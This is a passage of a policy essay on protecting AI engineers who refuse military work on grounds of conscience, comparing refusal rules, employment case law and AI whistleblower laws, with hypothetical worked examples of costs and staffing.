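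An employer could create the same problem by limiting the right to staff "in good standing". Suppose an engineer declines a targeting project, and her manager gives her a formal warning for not doing assigned work before she files her claim. She is then no longer in good standing and cannot claim. The American military rule has a similar flaw. The department can suspend an application once it starts disciplinary action against the applicant, and it will not discharge even a successful applicant until that action is over.

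The simplest solution is to leave out the condition. If the employer insists on it, the clause should require the employer to disregard any warning or poor rating that results from the refusal, and to assess the engineer's standing as of the day before she first raised her objection. She would still have to answer for unrelated misconduct, such as harassing a colleague, but that has no bearing on whether her objection is sincere.

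### A worked example: a panel or a signed statement

In a hypothetical lab of 1,200 staff, 40 claim the right to refuse a military project. Thirty are sincere, and the other ten just want a different assignment. A panel interviews all 40 and misjudges one in ten of each group.

The panel wrongly refuses three sincere engineers and excuses one insincere one. The three make up a quarter of the 12 people it refuses. If the lab instead accepted a signed statement from each person, it would refuse nobody who was sincere but would excuse all ten who were not.

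The result depends heavily on how many of the 40 claims are false:

| False claims out of 40 | Sincere people the panel refuses | False claims the panel grants | False claims granted on a signed statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4 |

If ten claims are false, the panel catches nine of them but wrongly rejects three sincere people. The panel is then worth having only if rejecting a sincere engineer is less than three times as bad as excusing an insincere one. If four claims are false, the panel rejects as many sincere people as insincere ones, as it does whenever the share of false claims equals its error rate.

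Refusing a sincere objector is surely more than three times as bad as excusing an insincere one. If a lab excuses an insincere objector, it loses her work on one project but gets it on another. A sincere objector who is refused has to resign or do something she believes to be seriously wrong. Requiring clear and convincing evidence, as the American rule does, would probably make the panel refuse more sincere people.

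The best argument for a panel is that signed statements would attract more false claims. If false claims rose from 10 to 30, the lab would have to reassign 60 people, or 5% of its staff, and half of them would have no moral objection. Signed statements would then excuse 29 more insincere people than a panel would, in order to avoid wrongly refusing three sincere ones, which makes the decision much closer. But a panel would also deter some sincere people who do not want to defend their convictions in front of colleagues, and the three wrongful refusals do not include them.

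False claims are probably less common in a lab than in an army, because a soldier might lie to save his life, while an engineer would usually gain only a project she likes better. The lab can reduce that temptation by applying her objection to every project with the same use, including prestigious ones. Broughton suggested that applicants in Canada write an account of how their objection developed and provide letters of support. A lab could ask for a shorter account and no letters.

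A signed statement is therefore the better starting point for most labs. The lab should be able to challenge a statement if it has specific evidence of dishonesty. For example, an engineer who refused to work on targeting for the Pentagon might later volunteer to do it for another country's military. Someone outside the engineer's management line should decide the challenge, the lab should have to prove its case, and the engineer should stay off the disputed work in the meantime.

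## Deciding what protection the refuser gets

The Canadian MPs wanted to give the Iraq resisters permanent residence in Canada, where their army could not reach them. Nobody proposed giving them back their army jobs, which most of them did not want.

An AI engineer has almost the opposite problem. She can resign whenever she likes, and if she is good, she may soon have an offer from another lab. But she has no general right to turn down one task and keep her job, pay and standing, and the Canadian motions contain nothing about how to give her one.

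The Canadian remedy fits foreign engineers on employer-sponsored visas better than it seems to. In the United States or Britain, such an engineer usually has about two months to find a new sponsor after her job ends, so if she resigns she could lose the right to live there as well as her salary. A longer paid notice period would help her more than a larger severance payment.

### Rules that already protect refusal of particular work

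Some laws already protect researchers and health staff who object to only one part of their job. In Britain, the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* covers fertility treatment and research on human embryos. Under section 38, a person with a conscientious objection to an activity the Act governs is not "under any duty, however arising," to take part in it. This appears to include duties under an employment contract, so a scientist could help patients with fertility treatment but decline to experiment on embryos.

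In court, she has to prove her objection, though in Scotland a sworn statement is enough. That is very similar to the signed statement that would suit most AI labs.

Section 38 removes the duty to do the work but does not mention dismissal, pay or alternative duties. An employer would probably struggle to justify dismissing someone for declining work she had no duty to do, but the section does not prevent the employer from passing her over for promotion. A court might also read "participating" as narrowly as Lady Hale read "participate" in the *Doogan* case, which would exclude people who only support the work.

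Frith (2019) explains that British professional guidance lets doctors object to certain activities, but not to treating particular patients or groups of patients. An AI company might want the same rule for customers, so that an engineer could refuse to build targeting software at all, but could not refuse to build it for just one country. This would exclude many selective refusers, who object to what a particular army will do with the software. An army also isn't in the position of a patient. But a company could fairly reject a refusal unrelated to how the software would be used, such as an engineer declining to help a hospital because of its patients' religion.

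The Church Amendments, which the US Congress passed in the 1970s, deal with the penalties that section 38 leaves out. They cover institutions that receive certain federal health funding. The U.S. Code (2010) forbids discrimination in the "employment, promotion, or termination of employment" of health care personnel who refuse to help with lawful research because of their "religious beliefs or moral convictions". It also forbids discrimination in "staff or other privileges", which in a hospital include the right to admit and treat patients. The equivalent at an AI lab would be computing power for experiments and early access to the newest models. An engineer without them can fall behind her colleagues even if she earns the same salary.

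A paragraph in *Church Amendments, 42 U.S.C. § 300a-7* protects any "individual", not just health staff, from having to assist in research that the Department of Health and Human Services fully or partly funds. It has no exception for hardship to the employer.

These rules depend on public funding, so a lab that trains a model with investors' money owes its engineers nothing under them. Enforcement is also weak. HHS's *Guidance on Nondiscrimination Protections under the Church Amendments* assigns enforcement to the department's Office for Civil Rights, and in 2010 a federal appeals court held that a nurse could not sue under the amendments herself.

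The amendments also forbid discrimination against people who *did* perform the lawful research. A lab should do the same, because an engineer who agrees to work on a contract that most of the team dislikes may need protection too.

Italian law comes closest to the protection an AI engineer would want. Article 1 of *Norme sull'obiezione di coscienza alla sperimentazione animale* (1993) lets people who oppose violence against all living beings declare an objection to any act connected with animal experiments. Article 4 forbids any penalty for refusing and requires public and private employers to move objectors to other work at the same grade and pay, as far as existing staffing allows, so an employer does not have to create a new post.

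The Italian law is less generous about who qualifies. On its face, Article 1 would not cover a researcher who accepts experiments on mice but not on monkeys, because she does not oppose violence against all living beings. This requirement resembles the armies' rule that an objector must oppose every war. A drafter could borrow Article 4 without Article 1.

### The German drug researchers

German courts protect refusers without a special statute. An employer may give instructions within the terms of the contract, but it must use its discretion fairly and take the employee's constitutional rights into account.

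The Federal Labour Court applied this rule on 24 May 1989 (2 AZR 285/88) to doctors in a drug company's research department. The company had dismissed them after they refused to help develop an anti-nausea medicine. It had noted that the medicine might also treat radiation sickness in a nuclear war, and the doctors feared this would make such a war easier to fight. Because the medicine also had an obvious peaceful use, the case is unusually close to that of an engineer who works on a general-purpose model.

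The court held that an employer may not assign work that puts an employee in an avoidable conflict of conscience. But if the company has no other work for the objector, it may be able to dismiss her. The court appears to have sent the case back for a lower court to determine whether the company had other work for the doctors. Kort (1990), in *Anmerkung zum Urteil des BAG vom 24.05.1989*, discussed the ruling as a matter of protection against dismissal. That description is fair, because the ruling did not give anyone a permanent right to a research job without the disputed research.

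Courts still use the balancing test from that case, as ArbG München's *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026) shows. A judge must give both the employee's conscience and the employer's freedom to run its business as much effect as possible. The judge considers how seriously the order interferes with the employee's conscience and how likely this is to happen again. The judge also takes into account that both sides accepted some limits on their freedom when they signed the contract.

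A Muslim shop assistant tested the same principles after he refused in February 2008 to work in the drinks section of a department store. GÖRG's *On the effectiveness of a dismissal based on an employee's refusal* reports that a regional court upheld his dismissal. The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) held in *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011) that an employer who insists on the task despite a serious conflict of faith may be misusing its discretion. The refusal can still justify dismissal if the employer cannot reasonably give the employee other work. The employee must also state exactly which tasks he cannot perform so that the employer can look for suitable work.

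Someone who knew about the conflict when signing the contract is in a weaker position. Stahlmecke (2015), in *Der Schauspieler im Spannungsfeld zwischen künstlerischer Inszenierung und seiner Glaubensfreiheit*, gives the example of an actor hired for a particular role, who cannot accept the part and later refuse it on grounds of faith. The case of a permanent member of the company, such as a Jewish actor told to play Hitler, is harder to decide because he could not know which plays would come up. Most AI engineers resemble the permanent actor, except those hired specifically for a lab's defence team.

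### The tram driver

In the Munich case, a tram driver convinced a court of his sincerity and still lost. The city's transport company had covered one tram in army camouflage and a recruitment slogan. The driver, one of roughly 650 at the company, had been a recognised conscientious objector since 1993. In January 2025 he and two colleagues told management that they could not drive the tram. The company answered that it could make no exceptions.

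On 30 May 2025 he ended up driving that tram. He radioed the dispatcher, and the company swapped the vehicle at the end of the line. It then gave him a written reprimand. They later settled the dispute over the reprimand, but the company asked the court to declare that he had to drive the tram in future.

On 20 May 2026 ArbG München ruled for the company. The court believed the driver, partly because he had raised the problem before the company assigned him the tram. But it held that driving an advertisement was only peripheral to his objection to war, and that he had encountered the tram only once in 21 months. It accepted that excusing one driver would be easy, but reasoned that equal treatment would oblige the company to do the same for all of its roughly 5,000 employees. Others might then refuse to drive or repair vehicles because of other advertisements. The driver's appeal is pending.

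The equal-treatment argument is too broad, because almost any employer could use it to turn down the first objector, however small the actual burden, by imagining thousands more. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission takes a better approach in its guidelines on religion, which state that a mere assumption that many others may ask is not evidence of undue hardship. Under a refusal clause, the company should count only the people who have actually refused, and it should be able to reopen the question if the number rises.

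The rest of the judgment is more encouraging for an AI engineer, because the court indicated that it would have to judge a regular assignment differently from a rare one. An engineer who fine-tunes a targeting model works on it every day, and her work is much closer to killing than a poster on the side of a tram is.

### When no special rule applies

Most American employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason unless a contract or a law forbids it. Some statutes protect people who refuse to break the law, but most military AI contracts are lawful.

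Grace Pierce, a doctor who directed research at the drug company Ortho, tried to use a broader exception. In 1975 she refused to work on a liquid diarrhoea medicine, meant partly for infants, because it contained a lot of saccharin, whose safety she thought was too uncertain. Ortho took her off the project and asked her to choose another. Her salary would have stayed the same, but she felt demoted. She resigned and sued.

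In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employer may not dismiss someone if doing so violates "a clear mandate of public policy". The mandate can come from statutes, regulations, court decisions and some professional codes of ethics. Pierce, a doctor who had objected to research on a medicine, lost because no such rule forbade the research and Ortho could not test the medicine on people until the Food and Drug Administration had reviewed the plan. The court warned of "chaos" if one doctor could decide "according to his or her individual conscience, whether a project should continue".

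That is a good reason to deny a researcher a veto, but a weaker one to deny her a transfer, since Ortho had already taken Pierce off the project and could continue without her. The court also held, however, that personal morals alone do not give an employee a right to keep her job while refusing research, and an engineer who objects to a lawful Pentagon contract would probably lose for the same reason. AI engineering also has no professional code with the legal standing of medicine's.

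Religious employees have more protection. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act requires employers to accommodate religious practice unless doing so causes undue hardship. For decades, many courts found undue hardship whenever an employer would bear more than a trivial cost. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test. Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian who delivered mail, had refused to work on Sundays. The court held that an employer must show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business", and sent the case back to the lower courts to apply that standard.

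A Quaker and an atheist at the same company might both refuse to tune a model for choosing targets. The Quaker can rely on *Groff*. The atheist may be able to as well, because the commission's guidelines treat moral beliefs as religious if a person holds them with the strength of traditional religious views. But Title VII does not protect purely political or social opinions. The company's lawyers will argue that an objection to one contract is political, and that argument is more likely to succeed against the atheist than against the Quaker, whose church has a long record of pacifism. The Church Amendments avoid this problem by protecting "moral convictions" as well as religious beliefs, and a lab should use the same words.

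### What companies have offered

In October 2018 some Microsoft employees were objecting to the company's bid for a large Pentagon cloud contract. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would keep selling technology to the US military. He added that, for employees who wanted to work on a different project or team for whatever reason, "we support talent mobility".

The offer was generous in that nobody had to prove a moral objection. But Smith promised only to support a move, without guaranteeing one. He did not say whether a new post would carry the same grade, how soon it would come, or what would happen if no team wanted the employee. Microsoft was also a huge company with many products, whereas a smaller AI lab may have one main model and far fewer teams the employee could join.

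In February 2019, Microsoft workers who opposed an army contract for its HoloLens headset criticised the offer of a transfer, pointing out that staff cannot ask to move if they do not know how the company will use their work. Some engineers had helped to build the headset before the contract existed. A transfer policy therefore needs a duty to provide the facts, like the one the German judges imposed in Major Pfaff's case.

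It is unclear whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft has a written policy that lets staff opt out of particular projects. The DeepMind staff are asking for such a right, which suggests that Google has not given them one. Managers at all four companies may well grant individual requests informally, but that can work only for a valued researcher with a sympathetic manager.

### Choosing between four kinds of protection

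Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $300,000 a year, plus $300,000 in shares that vest (become hers) over the same year. She refuses a project that will last 12 months. The figures are invented, and the table leaves out tax and changes in the share price.

| Protection | What she receives during the year | Her position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reassignment at the same grade and pay | $600,000 | In work, on something else |
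| Unpaid leave, with vesting paused | Nothing | Can return when the project ends |
| Severance of six months' salary; she keeps vested shares | $150,000 | Needs a new job |
| Protection from dismissal only | Up to $600,000, but the company may cut bonuses or future share grants | In work, perhaps with poor prospects |

Reassignment is the only option that gives her what she asked for, though the others have uses. Unpaid leave may suit someone who wanted time off anyway, but as the standard remedy it would cost this engineer $600,000, so only people with savings could afford to refuse. It also fails if the company extends the project every year.

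Severance is a reasonable last resort when the company has no other suitable work. Her vested shares should already belong to her, so a promise that she can keep them is valuable only if her contract allows the company to take them back. OpenAI's exit agreements contained such a threat until 2024. Letting some of her unvested shares vest early would be more valuable. If the next three months' shares vested early, the severance in the table would rise from $150,000 to $225,000.

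Protection from dismissal alone is the easiest promise for a company to make and the easiest to get round. A manager can keep the engineer on the payroll and give her dull work until she leaves. Polish doctors and nurses have a legal right to refuse some treatment on grounds of conscience, but the survey *Attitudes of Polish physicians, nurses and pharmacists* suggests that some are still afraid to use it. Of the 20 doctors who had considered using it, 17 had concerns. Most of those 17 feared losing their jobs or damaging relations with colleagues, and seven feared for their promotion. The numbers are small and cover fears rather than outcomes, but a right will not protect many staff if they are afraid to use it.

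A clause should cover promotion, bonuses, new share grants and computing power as well as dismissal. Motive is hard to prove, so if the company dismisses an engineer or denies or reduces any of these within a year of her refusal, it should have to show an unrelated reason. It might have a good one, since an engineer who moves to an unfamiliar field may be less productive for a few months. The clause could allow her time to settle in before her next performance review.

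### A worked example: two refusals, then twelve

In a hypothetical lab, a team of 40 engineers fills 40 full-time posts. Twelve posts serve a defence ministry, which may use the model to choose targets, and 28 serve hospitals, banks and other civilian customers. Four of the defence posts are on a classified network and require a security clearance, which eight engineers have. The other 32 engineers share the eight ordinary defence posts. Everyone rotates, and all 40 can do the civilian work.

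Before anyone refuses, an engineer without a clearance spends 13 weeks a year on defence work (8 posts × 52 weeks ÷ 32 people), and an engineer with a clearance spends 26. The table shows what happens when some refuse and take civilian posts instead.

| Who refuses | Defence work for each willing engineer without a clearance | Defence work for each willing engineer with a clearance |
|---|---|---|
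| Nobody | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 2 people, 1 with a clearance | 13.4 weeks | 29.7 weeks |
| 12 people, 2 with a clearance | 18.9 weeks | 34.7 weeks |
| 12 people, 6 with a clearance | 16 weeks | 52 weeks, and two posts are still empty |

If two people refuse, a manager could rearrange the schedule in an afternoon. Twelve refusals are more disruptive because almost a third of the team is unavailable for the contract. But if only two of the twelve have clearances, the lab can still fill every post without making anyone work longer hours.

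The real difficulty begins when a fifth engineer with a clearance refuses. Four refusals leave four people for the four classified posts, with nobody to cover for holidays. A fifth leaves a post empty, even if all 35 other engineers are happy to do defence work. Whether the refusers hold clearances therefore matters much more than how many people refuse.

An empty post is a hardship, but not necessarily an undue one. Suppose six engineers with clearances refuse, and the lab needs nine months to get two replacements cleared. Meanwhile it hires two cleared contractors at $10,000 a week each, which comes to $780,000 over 39 weeks. For a lab with annual revenue of $1 billion, that is less than 0.1% of revenue and would be hard to call substantial under the *Groff* test. For a start-up with annual revenue of $6 million, it is 13%, and the start-up would probably be right to call it undue. If the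 lab cannot find contractors at any reasonable price and will lose the contract, even a large company has a serious argument that the hardship is undue.

Under the German approach, a court would also consider how directly the work affects each engineer's conscience. Choosing targets is a strong case, so the court might expect the lab to accept a greater burden than an employer would have to accept over an advertisement on a tram.

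Agreeing on a limit beforehand is better than arguing later about the word "undue". The clause could cap the cost of all accommodations at, for example, 3% of what the disputed contract pays in a year. If the ministry pays $30 million, the cap is $900,000 and the lab must hire the contractors. Above the cap, the lab could offer severance instead of another post. A percentage also has the advantage of making a company that earns more from a contract spend more on the people who refuse to work on it.

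### Colleagues who do the work instead

Refused work still has to be done, often by a colleague who has no say in the arrangement. In the example with 12 refusals and no empty posts, the willing engineers with clearances spend almost nine more weeks a year on defence work. Some may have doubts that fall short of a refusal, and others may dislike working in a room where they cannot have their phones.

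Groff's colleagues had a similar complaint, because they had to cover for him when he would not work on Sundays. The lower court found that this had hurt morale. The Supreme Court held that such effects count only if they affect the conduct of the business, and that hostility to religion, or to accommodating it, does not count. The employer must also consider alternatives such as voluntary shift swaps before concluding that making others work overtime would be an undue hardship.

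The complaint is fair when an objector ends up with less work than everyone else, so a clause should require her to take on an equal amount of civilian work, including its night shifts and dull maintenance. The refuser in the example does this by filling a civilian post while a colleague fills the defence post. The colleague can refuse on the same terms if she also thinks the defence work is wrong.

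That leaves colleagues who don't think the work is wrong but would prefer not to do more of it. The lab can ask for volunteers and pay them extra. If each of the six willing engineers with clearances works nearly nine additional weeks, paying them $1,000 for each of those weeks will cost the lab about $52,000 a year. The lab should pay this itself and count it towards the cap. Taking the money from the refusers' salaries would charge them for objecting and give their colleagues a reason to resent them if the payments ever stopped.

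## Connecting refusal to whistleblowing

Moving an engineer to another team solves her own problem, but she may know something about the old project that people outside it need to hear. She may also have nothing to report, for example if she thinks it wrong to help any army choose targets and objects to a contract her company announced in a press release. Another engineer may discover that a targeting model mistakes ambulances for military trucks, report the fault, and stay on the project because she knows how to fix it.

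Someone who refuses a project on grounds of conscience needs different work, whether or not anyone agrees with her, while a whistleblower needs someone to investigate her claims, which her moral convictions don't make true or false. If a lab let staff refuse a project only after reporting wrongdoing, an engineer who objected to a publicly announced contract could never use the rule. If it moved everyone who reported a fault to other work, the project would lose the people who understood the fault best, and managers could use the rule to get rid of critics.

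The Canadian votes protected only refusal. A soldier could have applied to stay without disclosing anything about the war, and neither the motions nor Bill C-440 protected soldiers for speaking out, as Robin Long had. Soldiers living in Canada would hardly have needed that protection, because the army could not have punished them there. An engineer who stays in her job can still be punished by her employer, so she needs protection for speaking out as well as for refusing.

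### What the AI whistleblower laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, regulates the most advanced AI models and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act also regulates these models. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is still a bill. In Europe, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act.

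| Rule | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Is refusal protected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | No |
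| RAISE Act | Apparently no whistleblower clause | – | – | No, but New York's general labour law protects some refusals |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague who can act | No |
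| EU directive and AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants, former workers and some others | Breaches of the AI Act | The company's own channel or a public authority, and the public in some circumstances | No |

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover few people. The definition of a covered employee, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), would leave out most engineers who fine-tune a model for a customer. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report illegality.

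The act also sets a very high threshold for danger. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". SB 53 therefore probably doesn't protect a safety researcher worried about a lawful Pentagon targeting system.

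The act's procedures are more useful to a drafter. Large developers must let covered staff report anonymously, update them every month on the status of their report, and give directors a summary every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). A lab could include refusals in the same summary, without names. Directors should know if nine engineers have refused to work on the same contract, even if none of them has reported anything wrong.

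Sources disagree on whether New York's RAISE Act protects employees who report safety concerns. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists such protection, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final act has none and that legislators had already removed it in an earlier amendment. MultiState is probably right, because it traces the removal through the bill's history.

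### The federal bill and its gap

The federal bill would protect far more people than SB 53, and it would let them report dangers that break no law. The Institute for Law & AI considers the protection for these reports the bill's most important feature because it fills a gap in existing law. The engineer who found that a model mistook ambulances for trucks could tell a regulator or a member of Congress, even if no law required the model to be accurate. She would only need to reasonably believe that the company was failing to respond properly to a serious danger.

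An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate her and pay double her lost wages. She could not sign these rights away, and the employer could not force her into arbitration first. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to also protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious.

But the bill protects only "providing information" and helping an investigation. Suppose the engineer reports the fault on Monday and refuses to work on the model on Tuesday, and the company dismisses her on Friday. Under the bill's burden of proof, which comes from a law on airline safety, she would have to show that the report contributed to her dismissal. The company could still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, and her refusal to do assigned work might be that evidence. An engineer could therefore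 be safer if she reported a fault without also refusing to work.

An employer's motive for punishing an employee is hard to prove even when the employee hasn't refused any work. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A refusal clause should therefore forbid the employer from citing a protected refusal as its reason for punishing someone who has also made a report.

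### The proposals of autumn 2026

Congress has not passed the bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, tried in June 2026 to add AI whistleblower protection to the annual defence bill. Since then, the debate has focused more on testing and licensing than on whistleblowers. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate about the minimum it would accept in a federal AI law, and listed whistleblower protection only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention".

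*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced models: the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. All three would create a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. It is unclear whether SAFE or MONITOR would protect whistleblowers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes incident reporting and outside checks under SAFE but does not mention employees who raise concerns.

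An earlier draft of FRONTIER, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), had a section on "anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers". A forum post, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, praises that section for covering the whole industry and suggests that the July version of FRONTIER left it out.

Two narrower bills may matter more to engineers with military customers or broken promises to report:

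- On 9 October three House members introduced protection for people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, according to Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).
- The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act was on the House's list of business for 30 November, Newsroom America reported.

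The contractors bill would build on a law that already protects defence contractors' staff who report illegality, gross mismanagement of a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A 2023 version of the bill would also have protected staff who refused an order to break a law related to the contract. If the current text keeps that clause, the bill could be the only one of these federal proposals to protect refusal, though it would not protect anyone who refused a lawful order on grounds of conscience.

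### Europe and Britain

The EU directive protects a wide range of people and lets them go to the public if the authorities do not act in time, or if the danger is imminent or manifest. But it covers only breaches of EU law, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An engineer at a Paris lab could report that a general-purpose model broke the Act's safety rules, but she could not use the Act to report that an army was using a purely military version of the model to choose targets.

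The directive does not apply in Britain, where DeepMind's staff are campaigning. British law protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to anyone's health or safety. This protection is broader than SB 53's because it covers every worker and has no 50-casualty threshold. The DeepMind engineer who says his emails and leaflets made him a whistleblower is relying on these rules.

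### Older laws that do protect refusal

Legislators have protected refusal for decades, though mostly where the employee thinks the work is illegal.

Section 1102.5(c) of California's Labor Code forbids retaliation against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would break a law or regulation. It covers all the staff of a San Francisco lab, not just its safety team. But in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a state appeal court held that a refusal is protected only if the activity would actually be illegal. By contrast, an employee who reports a suspected crime needs only reasonable grounds for suspicion.

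This is backwards for secret work. Suppose an engineer reasonably but mistakenly believes that a surveillance contract is illegal. The law protects her if she reports it to the attorney general, but the company can dismiss her if she quietly asks to work on something else, even though the report may cause the company far more trouble.

New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986 is more generous. It protects employees who object to or refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe is illegal, fraudulent or "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on public health, safety, welfare or the environment. The phrase comes from the case of Grace Pierce, the doctor who lost her claim over the saccharin medicine in 1980.

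The act can also cover dangers to people outside New Jersey. Mobil dismissed Myron Mehlman, a toxicologist, after he warned managers of its Japanese subsidiary that their petrol contained too much benzene. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court held that the act could protect him even though the people at risk were in Japan. An AI engineer could make the same argument about foreign civilians, but she would still have to identify a clear public policy against the work. The company would answer that a contract with the elected government is itself public policy. She might point to the laws of war if she had evidence that the model could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers, but she would probably lose if her only objection was that the war was wrong.

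Section 740 of New York's Labor Law goes furthest in protecting workers who object to dangerous work. Since 2022 it has protected employees, former employees and many contractors who report an activity they reasonably believe is illegal *or* poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It equally protects any of them who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" such an activity. The engineer with the ambulance problem could therefore report it, refuse to work on it, or both. A lab might argue that the legislature did not mean "the public" to include people in a foreign war zone, and it is unclear whether a court would agree. Even so, this general labour law gives an engineer in New York more protection than any of the new AI laws do.

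A less well-known British protection bars employers from dismissing someone for taking appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger he reasonably believes to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public. An engineer who refuses to put a faulty targeting model into service during a war therefore has at least an arguable case, but one who refuses to train a model that an army might use next year does not, because the danger is not imminent.

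### The nuclear industry's rule

The US Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear industry workers who refuse to do something that nuclear law forbids, "if the employee has identified the alleged illegality to the employer". The Act would cover hardly any AI engineers, but it connects refusal to disclosure more carefully than the other statutes do. The worker does not have to tell a regulator, and the employer gets a chance to correct a mistake.

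The Labor Department, which hears these cases, has also protected refusals based on danger. In *Pensyl v. Catalytic* (1984) it ruled that a worker may refuse to work if he reasonably and in good faith believes that conditions are unsafe. He loses the protection once responsible managers have investigated, found the work safe and adequately explained why.

That is close to what the German court required of Major Pfaff's superiors, and it suits disputes about facts. If an engineer refuses because she thinks a model confuses ambulances with trucks, the lab can test the model and show her the results. It does not suit moral disagreements, because no test result will satisfy someone who thinks the model should not choose targets even when it is accurate. If her refusal expired once the lab had given an explanation, the clause would only give her a few weeks' delay. The drafter should therefore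 let a refusal based on danger end when the employer disproves the danger, but let one based on conscience last as long as the work does.

An employer may ask for a reason for either kind of refusal, but it should not demand evidence of wrongdoing from an employee who alleges none. If her reason describes a crime or a danger, the manager who receives it should have to pass it to the people who investigate such reports and tell her he has done so. Otherwise the company could reassign her without investigating a serious warning.

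### Secret contracts

Secrecy limits an engineer's rights before she has decided whether to object. On a classified contract, she can see a document only if she has a security clearance and the government accepts that she needs the document for her work. She may know that she is improving a model's analysis of aerial photographs but not be allowed to ask what the photographs are for.

An employee who learns that her work has a classified use may be unable to explain why she refuses to do it. Telling an uncleared manager or union representative about that use could be a crime, and so could typing it into the company's ordinary personnel system. If a lab told all its staff that three people had refused "target selection for a new customer", even that summary might reveal that a secret contract exists.

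A refusal form should therefore ask for nothing classified. The engineer could tick a use from a list and state that her assignment falls under it. This is another reason to base the right to refuse on what a contract permits. If the lab disputes her claim, someone with access to the contract has to decide. The government customer controls that access and could deny it to everyone on a review panel, so the lab should get the customer to agree to a cleared reviewer before signing. If there is no such reviewer, the lab should have to accept the engineer's statement.

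The channels for reporting classified wrongdoing are narrow. The main US law protecting whistleblowers at defence contractors does not cover contractors' staff who work for intelligence agencies, including those within the Pentagon. These staff can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who can pass it on to the intelligence committees of Congress. But the statutory definition excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", and most officials would describe an objection to a lawful war that way. British law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, as leaking official secrets usually is.

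Trade secrets are less of an obstacle. A 2016 federal law gives employees immunity for disclosing them in confidence to a lawyer or government official in order to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover an employee whose only complaint is that a lawful use is dangerous.

### Promises not to criticise

Confidentiality terms protect information, while non-disparagement terms forbid criticism even if it uses only public facts. Both can last long after the job ends.

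Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes a complaint about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. OpenAI says it has since fixed the agreements.

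SB 53 bars contracts that stop covered employees from making the reports it protects, and the federal bill would override any agreement to waive the rights it grants. AIWI wants the bill to also forbid employers from discouraging reports, as a Securities and Exchange Commission rule already does for reports to that agency. All these provisions concern reports made to someone with authority about wrongdoing or danger, so none would let a former engineer tell a newspaper, "I refused to work on the Pentagon contract because I think it is wrong."

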